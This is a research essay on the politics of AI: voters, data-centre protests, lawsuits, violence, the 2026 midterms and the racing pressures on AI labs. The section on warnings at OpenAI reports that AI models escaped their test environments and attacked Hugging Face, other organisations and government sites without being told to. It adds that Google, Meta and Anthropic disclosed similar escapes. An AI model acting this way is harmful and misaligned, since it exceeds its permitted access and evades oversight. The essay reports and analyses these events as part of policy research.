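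The research on civil war mostly concerns countries with weak governments and deep ethnic divisions, so it provides little evidence about the risk in the United States or western Europe. Elsewhere, AI could widen existing gaps between groups. It might work badly in a minority's language, or a government might give the best jobs and tools to its own ethnic group. Either could increase the risk of conflict while barely changing the country's overall income inequality.

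## How exposure to AI affects voters

Industrial robots moved some voters in Europe and the United States to the right. Studies of AI have found shifts to both the left and the right, partly because researchers define exposure differently. Some count the jobs AI has created, some estimate which tasks it could take over, and some ask people what they expect. Nearly all of these studies concern how AI affects people's earnings from work, so they are poor evidence of whether voters resent the people who own it.

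### AI hiring and the 2024 presidential election

US counties where employers advertised more AI jobs moved towards the Democrats between 2020 and 2024, relative to other counties, according to *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared presidential results in 2,715 counties with millions of online job advertisements.

They used a shift-share design, which took the rise in the share of advertisements asking for AI skills in each occupation and weighted it by that occupation's share of the county's jobs in about 2009. Suppose the share of such advertisements rose by 2 percentage points for programmers, who held 5% of the county's jobs, and stayed the same for every other occupation. The county's exposure would then be 0.1 percentage points, or one advertisement in a thousand. That is about one standard deviation, a measure of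 how much counties typically differ.

An increase of one standard deviation raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2 to 4.6. It also raised the chance that a county would switch to the Democrats by 6.4 points. The Democrats still lost the election, so the estimate means they did better in these counties than they would have without the AI hiring.

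Antoniades and colleagues think this happened partly because voters rewarded the government for a good job market. In a large election survey, moderates and independents in places with more AI hiring reported less unemployment, had a better opinion of the economy and were more likely to approve of President Biden. Democrats gained the most, about 5 points, in places where Republicans had previously won more than 70% of the vote.

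AI hiring also changed who lived in a county by attracting graduates, who lean Democratic. The share of graduates rose in Democratic strongholds, where the party gained about 2 points, but not in Republican ones. Such gains do not necessarily increase the party's national vote, because a Democratic programmer who moves from Ohio to Seattle adds a vote in Seattle but removes one from Ohio.

An influx of graduates would help the Democrats whoever was president, but voters rewarding the government for a boom might help whichever party held the White House. The Democrats held it when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and for the next two years, so moderates who wanted to reward the government had to vote for them. The 2028 election should help separate the two explanations, since the incumbents will then be Republicans. Voters don't always reward incumbents for a boom, though. Antoniades and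 colleagues cite a study which found that the US fracking boom raised the Republican vote and doubled the chance that a Republican would unseat a Democrat.

The researchers adjusted for robots, Chinese imports, Covid-19 and union strength. They also repeated the analysis for 2016 to 2020, before firms had widely adopted AI, and found no comparable effect. Even so, the result calls for caution, partly because 3.4 points is a surprisingly large effect for one job advertisement in a thousand. Also, the robot studies use national changes, while this one uses changes in each county's own advertisements. A county that was prospering for other reasons might have advertised more AI jobs and also rewarded the party in power.

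The estimates are also hard to reconcile, unless the paper defines the margin of victory in an unusual way. In a two-party race, a 3.4-point gain in the Democrats' share should improve their margin by about 6.8 points, but the estimated effect on their margin of victory is only about 0.5 points.

Job advertisements also record hiring and not losses. A firm that replaces 50 clerks with a chatbot may not post any.

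### Why the European studies disagree

In Western Europe, workers in jobs with high AI exposure are less favourable than other workers to redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more favourable to the mainstream right. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is because these workers tend to expect AI to make them more productive and better paid without making their jobs much less secure. If they are right, they need redistribution less, and so have less reason to vote for a populist right that increasingly supports welfare spending.

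Padilla's *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* found nearly the opposite. Across 26 European countries, workers more exposed to AI were more likely to support the radical right. Padilla's analysis suggests they blamed migration for the effects of technology and had lost trust in politics. Wu found similarly misplaced blame among American workers at risk from earlier kinds of automation.

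*The Political Effects of the AI Revolution* (Knotz, 2025) may help reconcile these results by distinguishing exposure from complementarity, which is how far AI would help people do a job instead of replacing them. For example, a doctor might use AI to read scans but still have to examine patients and choose their treatment, so her job would have high exposure and high complementarity. A translator's job might have high exposure but low complementarity.

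Knotz found that greater exposure to AI, together with complementarity, lowered support for redistribution and for right-wing populists. High complementarity without exposure raised support for both. Lall and Padilla could therefore both be right if the exposed workers in Lall's study are mostly people AI helps and those in Padilla's are mostly people it could replace.

Their measures could well classify different people as exposed to AI. Padilla compares the tasks in each occupation with the abilities that AI patents describe. A patent shows what an invention is supposed to do, but not whether any employer has bought it or whether the workers who use it are better off. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) shows that current models differ widely in which occupations they rate as vulnerable to AI, so an accountant could be rated highly exposed in one study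 and fairly safe in another.

The studies' results may also depend on whether they adjust for skill. AI exposure tends to be high in jobs that require a lot of education, and educated people are less likely to vote for the radical right for many reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose that 5% of graduates and 15% of other workers would vote for the radical right if AI did not affect their jobs, and that exposure adds 2 points in both groups. If graduates make up 80% of exposed workers but 20% of the rest, then 9% of exposed workers vote for the radical right, compared with 13% of the others. In a study that did not adjust for skill, exposure would seem to reduce support by 4 points, although it actually increases support by 2.

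These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises in real data. *Automation risks versus skill requirements* examines how the risk of automation relates to people's economic expectations and politics, using the European Social Survey, a long-running survey of political attitudes. The expected links generally disappeared once the paper adjusted for the skill a job requires. People in more skilled jobs expected fewer financial difficulties, were less supportive of redistribution and were less likely to vote for the radical right. Some of what researchers attribute to AI may therefore be a long-standing difference between professionals and other workers.

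The periods these studies cover make this more likely. Padilla used three rounds of the European Social Survey, conducted between 2016 and 2022, so none of these people had lost work to ChatGPT. Knotz used rounds of the same survey going back about two decades and found that the combined effect of exposure and complementarity had weakened over time. If a job's exposure to AI predicted votes better when hardly anyone used AI, something else about the job must explain much of the link. But Knotz also found that the effect of complementarity without exposure had strengthened, which would fit better with AI's influence growing.

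### Trust in democracy

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each person is told. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) begins with survey data on 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents tended to think AI replaced more jobs than it created. Those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers adjusted for political views and personal characteristics. The belief was especially common in economically developed countries, according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes toward democracy*.

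The researchers then ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read that AI would replace human labour in future, and others read that it would create new jobs. Those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. ScienceBlog reports a "very large" effect but gives no figure.

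The experiment compared a gloomy story with a hopeful one, so it cannot show how much of the difference in trust came from the gloomy story lowering it and how much from the hopeful one raising it. People were also responding to an imagined future they had just read about, and the effect may have faded within days.

The fall in willingness to engage matters most for the claim that uneven access leads to unrest. If people respond to the threat of losing work by withdrawing from politics, quiet domination becomes more likely than revolt. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In their experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, politicising AI reduced its potential to mobilise people. They published the paper in March, before AI became a prominent issue in the US midterm elections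 of November 2026.

### What frightened workers want from governments

Experiments give little support to the common theory that people who fear for their jobs demand more help from the state as a form of insurance. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes a series of studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave people information about the risk of automation, sometimes for their own job. The information changed what they believed about automation but not which policies they wanted.

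Anil Menon and Zhang later tested whether people would respond more strongly if the threat seemed closer. They told some of 2,440 American adults that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that all three forecasts made people more aware of the risk of automation, but only the 2060 forecast made them significantly more worried about losing their jobs. The researchers suggested people may have found the distant date more believable.

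Many workers may also have been worried already, in which case one more warning would add little. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that US workers, on average, put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%.

*The Impact of Fear of Automation*, by Golin and Rauh, found that American workers who feared automation were more likely to hold populist attitudes, want higher taxes and government payments, and plan to join a union. Telling workers the estimated risk to their own occupation changed the levels of taxes and payments they preferred. This conflicts with Zhang's results. More personal information alone cannot explain the difference, because Zhang also told some people about their own jobs. Asking people to choose a level of tax may reveal small changes of opinion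 that asking whether they support a policy would miss.

Using AI may change people's political views without making them more worried about their own jobs. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues recruited 1,041 working-age Britons with ChatGPT accounts and gave them three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Those encouraged to use it thought their own jobs were at no greater risk than the others did. They liked AI more and were less supportive of government limits on it, but they also supported more generous social policies and placed themselves further to the left.

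Haslberger and colleagues think that using ChatGPT made people hopeful about their own prospects but concerned about others'. Before the experiment, they predicted that participants would move to the left, but they expected fear of losing work to be the cause. They added the explanation about concern for others later, so it needs a separate test. Their participants were also early adopters, who may have been unusually confident of benefiting from AI.

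What people want from governments seems to depend partly on how they think AI affects the whole economy. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. They asked what would happen to profits, prices, product quality, wages and jobs when a company adopted AI, then used a statistical method to sort people with similar answers into four groups:

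- 37.5% thought AI would replace workers' skills and lower wages, and that companies would benefit while consumers paid more for worse products.
- 33.5% thought AI would make workers better at their jobs and improve products, although many expected prices to rise and hiring to fall.
- 17% did not know what would happen.
- 12% expected little change.

Participants could then choose up to three of ten policies. Compared with those who expected AI to help workers, those who expected it to replace them were more likely to choose taxing AI, regulating it and cutting immigration, and less likely to choose education and retraining. Regulating AI and retraining workers were still the most popular choices overall. Support for regulation could make AI development more careful if it led to rules on testing. However, the list presented regulation as a way to deal with the harms of technological change,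 and many participants may have chosen it to protect jobs rather than to prevent accidents.

The same fears were associated with different votes in the two countries. Americans who expected AI to replace workers were more likely than the optimists to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020, while Canadians who expected this were more likely to have voted for the left-wing New Democratic Party in 2021. Both elections took place before ChatGPT was released, so fear of it cannot have caused those votes. People may instead interpret AI in light of political views they already hold.

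Borwein and colleagues also told some participants about AI's possible benefits for different types of workers, but this barely changed what they expected. Politicians may therefore do better by appealing to existing beliefs about AI than by trying to create new ones. Borwein and colleagues think AI is easier to turn into a political issue than earlier automation was, because it threatens more people, including well-paid professionals. But Antoniades and colleagues note that Andrew Yang attracted little support when he centred his 2020 presidential campaign on jobs lost to technology.

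### Attachment to work and belief in a rigged system

Government payments did little to stop workers displaced by earlier technologies from turning to populists, perhaps because these workers had lost more than pay. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) examined this possibility by surveying 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Jacobs works at Oxford University and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

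Jacobs asked people how much they valued different aspects of work, then divided 6,224 of them into four groups by what they valued most. Jacobs also asked workers whether they would give up their jobs for a guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%. About three-quarters would leave for their full salary or less, but a fifth would not leave even for 120%.

| What people valued most | Share of those classified | Refused 120% of salary | Link between expected harm to industry and belief in a rigged system (UK) |
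|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | 0.21 |
| Purpose, learning and contributing to society | 33% | 23% | 0.23 |
| Belonging and socialising | 23% | 17% | 0.15 |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 17% | 0.30 |

The last column comes from questions that only British participants answered, about how far they agreed that the political and economic system was rigged to serve the rich and powerful. This is as close as any of these studies comes to measuring resentment of AI's owners. A figure of 0.21 means that people whose expectations for jobs in their own industry were one standard deviation worse agreed more strongly, by 0.21 standard deviations. For comparison, Britons in the lowest third of household incomes scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those in the highest third.

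People who expected AI to replace their own job were hardly any more likely to think the system was rigged. The link was 0.03 or less in all four groups. This may be because some of them also expected to find another job, perhaps a better one. Among people who expected to be replaced, about half of those who mainly valued something other than pay thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those who mainly valued pay. Researchers who ask only whether people expect AI to replace their jobs could therefore misjudge how aggrieved those people are.

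Jacobs argues that people who care about more than pay react more strongly when they expect AI to damage their industry. The evidence is mixed. Among these people, expecting such damage was more strongly linked to believing that AI would harm their country's politics (0.48 to 0.54, compared with 0.41 among those who mainly valued pay). But the differences between groups in the link to belief in a rigged system were too small to distinguish from chance, and that link was weakest among people who valued belonging.

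Among people who valued purpose, each standard deviation increase in expected harm was associated with about 18% lower odds of intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party. The odds were about 13% lower among those who valued status, and the other two groups showed no clear link. Jacobs counts right-wing and populist parties together, so these figures would not show whether people moved from a conservative party to a populist one.

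In Britain, office workers who expected AI to replace their jobs were more supportive of redistribution, while manual and service workers who expected the same were not. This fits the idea that AI could help left-wing populists more than robots did.

Jacobs emphasises that all these links are correlations. A pessimist may expect AI to ruin her industry and also believe that the system is rigged, without either belief causing the other. Someone who already distrusts the government may also see AI as further proof of the government's failings.

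### What could change if many people lost their jobs

Most of these studies describe people who still have work. Jacobs's four groups exclude the 1,128 participants without work, including any who had lost a job to AI and not found another. Imagining redundancy for a few minutes in a survey does not necessarily show people how they would feel after six months of rejected applications. Haslberger and colleagues point out that giving people information about a technology often fails to change their behaviour even when real exposure to it does. ScienceBlog reports that Menon and Zhang acknowledge that a single survey cannot track how views change over months or years.

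People also answer surveys alone. If a large employer dismissed half its staff, the dismissed workers would talk to each other, and unions and politicians would offer them explanations and someone to blame. The experiments exclude such influences, which may have helped the Swing riots to spread. Mass redundancies could therefore still lead to mass protest, even if people in a study become less willing to engage after reading a short text.

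The US election results are no better as a guide to mass displacement, because they come from a period when AI hiring was growing. They cannot simply be scaled up. If one more AI job advertisement in a thousand adds 3.4 points to the Democratic vote, ten more would add an implausible 34 points. The effect could also change direction. Antoniades and colleagues theorize that moderates would punish the party in power if AI destroyed jobs in their area, and they expect educated office workers to face higher risks as AI spreads. Job losses could therefore bring down a later government of either party, even if growth in AI hiring had helped the government before it.

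A study that followed the same people from before they lost their jobs to AI until a year or two afterwards would provide better evidence. Comparing them with people who lost similar jobs at the same time for other reasons would show whether voters care that AI was the cause.

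## Protest, violence and elections over AI

Since 2025, many people have blocked data centres, gone on strike, sued AI companies or voted for restrictions on AI, and a few have turned to violence. Some complain about who owns AI or earns from it, as we would expect if uneven gains were the cause, but many complain about other things.

### Opposition to data centres

The most widespread protest in the United States has been local opposition to data centres. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026, roughly as many as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the group's count fell to 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the next three months. That still amounted to more than half of the large projects the group began tracking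 in that period.

These figures combine projects that opponents stopped with projects that are only delayed. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a narrower count by the firm Relae, which found that community opposition stopped 16 projects between July and September, up from seven a year earlier. Of the 16, local governments formally refused seven and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five.

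The number of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 a few months later, according to Fortune (2026). Growth had almost stopped by the summer, when there were 843 groups, with at least one in every state except Hawaii. Politicians from both parties proposed statewide moratoriums. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes a campaign that Black environmental organisers had run for years.

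On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. They voted against data centres in all but one of the measures, according to Trapnell (2026), *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and others banned all data centres.

Trapnell says the usual worries about data centres are water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local grids. People might object to a large factory for the same reasons, whoever owned it. Other complaints are about who pays and who gains. One resident told local media that utility customers, not the developer, pay for network improvements. In Texas, a sales-tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026)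 quotes an El Paso organiser who said rural voters understood that "the same people who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centres.

The Texas complaint comes closest to resentment of uneven gains, though residents there blame the politicians who granted the tax break as much as the companies that received it. Seeing how residents react when a developer pays for the grid upgrades and its full share of tax could help tell the motives apart. Opposition should soften among those who mainly resent the unfairness, but not among those who dislike the noise or are expressing a wider anxiety about AI. Amodei thinks much of the opposition comes from that wider anxiety.

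### Strikes and lawsuits

American video-game performers in the union SAG-AFTRA went on strike in July 2024 over AI's threat to their jobs and earnings, since a studio with a copy of an actor's voice could keep using it without hiring the actor. Because studios still needed them, the performers were able to win a contract that requires companies to get their consent before making AI replicas of them, and they returned to work in mid-2025.

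People have gone to court over a wider range of grievances. Authors and publishers have sued AI companies for training models on their work without payment, which is a complaint about who earns from AI. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

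The most ambitious case is about loss of control over AI. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, a danger that does not depend on who owns the companies.

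### Violence

Fear of AI itself, rather than anger about money, seems to have motivated the best-documented attack. Authorities allege that on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old Texan threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set a gate on fire. The man then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to court documents, he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

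*Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (HSToday, 2026) describes federal charges that include attempted destruction of property with explosives. San Francisco's district attorney also charged the man with attempting to kill Altman and a security guard, according to *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026). Barr adds that gunfire struck the house a few days later. The gunfire alone does not indicate a motive related to AI.

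In some places, disputes over data centres have also led to threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings, according to *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026). *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026) reports that Arizona prosecutors accuse a man of planting a bomb at an electricity substation that serves a data centre, injuring himself and causing nearly $148,000 of damage. The choice of target does not establish a motive.

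Some threats are weak evidence of public anger. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) concerns a man who told Claude he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. He was apparently joking, after growing frustrated with the chatbot's answers.

Unrest over AI has so far been tiny compared with the unrest of earlier industrial change. The Swing rioters, who were farm labourers, carried out more than 3,000 attacks in two years, in a country with roughly one twenty-fifth of the present US population. In 1812 Britain sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines. Opponents of AI have so far relied mostly on petitions, planning meetings and votes. But they have lost much less than the farm labourers had, so the present calm is weak evidence of how people would behave after heavier losses.

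### The US midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, counted 256 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few races undecided. WilmerHale thought many factors contributed but singled out AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and the time children spend with chatbots.

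In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) gave AI a smaller role, judging that it had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. Polls from before the election support this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, cite one in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, compared with 22% who named the economy. Even if 0.5% of all voters had switched from the Republicans to the Democrats because of AI, the gap between the parties would have moved by only one percentage point.

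The two readings are compatible, because WilmerHale describes what candidates talked about and Hashim describes what influenced voters. Campaigns evidently thought the subject was worth spending on, as technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. The party's messages in House battlegrounds often attacked Republicans for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for data-centre developers, which is a complaint about uneven gains. One advertisement in Montana instead featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

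The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* goes further than Transformer, attributing the Democrats' victories partly to voters' growing anxiety about AI and technology. This link is hard to establish from the result alone, because the president's party loses House seats in nearly every midterm. The Daily Yonder, a rural news site, found that local data centres had a mixed effect on the vote in rural counties.

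AI may have mattered more as an example of something voters already disliked. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) think AI touched on worries about the economy and corruption, and on a sense that the government serves the wealthy. If so, AI's uneven gains added to an older grievance, and voters might have punished the government even without those gains.

Far more people fear AI than base their vote on it. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity".

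### What parties say about AI and work

Outside the United States, the best evidence on how politicians treat AI comes from parliamentary speeches. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for AI and automation terms in many languages, which left 19,411 speeches. They then used a Google language model to select the 5,317 that connected AI to work, and to record whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted governments to do. The model was not given the speaker's type of party. In a test on 538 speeches, it agreed with a human coder on relevance 97.8% of the time.

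Politicians still rarely discuss AI and work. The share of speeches that did so roughly tripled, but only from about 0.2% in 2023 to 0.6% in early 2026. Liberal parties raised the subject most, and green and radical-left parties least, though these differences were small enough to be due to chance. What the parties said differed much more:

| Type of party | View of AI's effect on work | Most common response |
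|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about nine in ten speeches | Regulate or restrict AI |
| Green | Threat more often than opportunity | Evenly split between regulating AI and promoting it |
| Social democratic | Threat and opportunity about equally | Promote AI and invest in it |
| Liberal, Christian democratic, conservative and radical right | Opportunity in 80–86% of speeches, threat in about a third | Promote AI and invest in it |

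Radical-right politicians have not tried to turn AI into a grievance, which is surprising because the European robot studies found that workers exposed to automation were more likely to vote for the radical right. Instead, they talk about national competitiveness, much as mainstream conservatives do. The parties that attack AI are currently mainly on the left. That could change, since parties in government were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition, and a radical-right party might use the issue against a government that promotes AI.

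Only 2.3% of the responses that speakers proposed were compensation for people who lose out, such as income support, redistribution or shorter working hours. Promotion and investment made up 55.2%, regulation and restriction 21.8%, and training 20.6%. Politicians who thought their voters resented AI's uneven gains would presumably propose compensation more often. However, the 2.3% excludes taxes meant to discourage companies from replacing workers, which Chueri and Törnberg count as regulation. They also suggest that too few people may have lost work to form a constituency.

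The figures include speeches about electricity bills, children or catastrophic risk only if the speaker also linked AI to work. "Regulation" covers measures such as limits on workplace surveillance and a say for workers in how employers use AI, so the fifth of responses that called for it did not necessarily call for safety tests on frontier models.

### Whether backlash makes AI safer

Much of the backlash has produced measures that don't address how carefully AI is built. State legislators filed more than 300 data-centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. New York later began the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. According to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), such pauses give officials time to write rules on land, water, electricity and infrastructure. These rules don't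 require companies to test their models before release.

Such measures could affect safety indirectly. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity. A shortage of compute might slow every American developer and give safety researchers more time. But safety research also needs compute, and a company in a close race might cut safety research's share first. Developers could also build data centres in countries with weaker oversight.

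Child safety is the clearest case of public anger leading to a safety rule. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. She then campaigned for a California bill on companion chatbots, SB 243, which became law in October 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know to be children that the chatbot is not human. The law makes companies more careful about how they deploy AI, but it does not deal with loss of control over AI, and the anger behind it was not about wealth.

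Senator Bernie Sanders's proposals come closer to linking economic grievance to AI safety. In October 2025 he released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objects that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

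The bill has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress. The sequence shows how a politician can turn anger about jobs into a demand for much slower development, but the anger may not have caused the demand, since Sanders could have come to fear superintelligence for separate reasons.

The midterms made binding safety rules more likely. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. The Democrats would need a few Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two further proposals from November: a Californian plan for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors of AI companies, and a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that covers catastrophic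 risks from AI that improves itself. The election was not the only reason for these proposals, since people in AI policy had also been alarmed that month by a report that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's own research.

Backlash can also make a government more hostile to safety rules. In September 2026 the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump responded by denouncing "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", which he said pleased only China. He treated people who wanted safety laws and people who objected to noise from data centres as one hostile campaign, and used rivalry with China as a reason to reject both. Later that month, however, he signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments, with AI companies.

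Leading the Future, a political spending group that Hashim and Irwin say aims to discourage AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It began before the surge in data-centre protests, so it was probably responding more to proposed laws than to public anger. The group weakened as that anger grew. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and its candidate lost the only competitive midterm race it entered, while groups that favour AI safety did well.

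Companies may resist more quietly in future. Because Democrats in Congress are preparing hearings and subpoenas, WilmerHale advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that any promises match what they tell regulators. This advice could discourage safety promises that companies do not intend to keep, but it could also discourage sincere ones. The November lawsuit uses executives' public warnings about AI as evidence against their companies, which gives executives who expect similar lawsuits a reason to keep future warnings private.

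## What AI companies have done under competition

The race models predict that a developer will take fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. The leading AI companies have had close rivals for several years, so their record is the most direct evidence on whether rivalry makes development less careful. Company policies and a few internal messages document part of it. Most accounts of skipped or hurried safety work come from staff, often unnamed, and claims that rivals were the reason usually come from staff or outside observers.

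### Shorter tests and late reports

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff had complained about GPT-4o, a model released that May. They said the company had squeezed its main safety tests into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

The Financial Times published a broader account in April 2025, based on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. Staff and outside groups had only days to test the latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. The sources blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That may be true, but automated tests mostly check for dangers people have already thought of. One person who tested GPT-4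 said testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

Some AI companies have released models to the public before publishing a safety report, or without publishing a separate one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI published no separate report for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, then an independent company and now SpaceX's AI division, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August. Outsiders therefore had to wait for safety information while the public was already using the models, though this does not show that the companies had skipped the tests.

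### The warnings at OpenAI

The best-documented case is more recent. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) is based partly on internal emails. Marcus (2026) reproduces its opening paragraphs in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Two employees wrote to top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests of their abilities. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several other organisations.

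The emails show that employees warned the executives and that the executives cited the release schedule. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the employees. As far as the Times described them, neither the emails nor the employees' account mentions a rival.

Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026), in *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times report, cites an outsider, Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security. Saxe thought OpenAI's security was about what he would expect from a laboratory that had grown extremely fast in four years and cared more about beating competitors than protecting its own systems. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, blamed greed, and the emails could fit either explanation.

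Evidence also suggests that OpenAI's problems began before competition became intense. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff had raised concerns about security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI already had rivals, but ChatGPT had not yet set off the commercial race. Poor security could have come from rapid growth or from managers who did not think security was important, and competition could then have made the problem harder to fix.

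OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every safety concern seriously but needed to improve faster, according to another Chinese summary, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (Yang [杨], 2026). Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed that models had escaped from tests and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. OpenAI had the most incidents, more than a dozen. In some of them, its models tried to break into organisations' systems, including US government websites, without being told to.

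The attacks then slowed OpenAI down. Phoenix reports that OpenAI paused training its most advanced models and decided not to release one called GPT-6.1 Astra. Since rushing can lead to such delays, even a selfish developer has some reason to test properly. But OpenAI was delayed only because the failure became visible, and a company that rushes and is lucky gets its early release without the delay.

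### Policies that allow for a careless rival

Some companies have written competition into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous capabilities. In an April 2025 revision, OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

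Anthropic has made similar exceptions in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and they have become broader. In the first version, from 2023, it said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In the October 2024 version, the exception covered any developer that had passed a dangerous capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would be small in that case, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It promised to acknowledge the danger openly and to press the US government for regulation.

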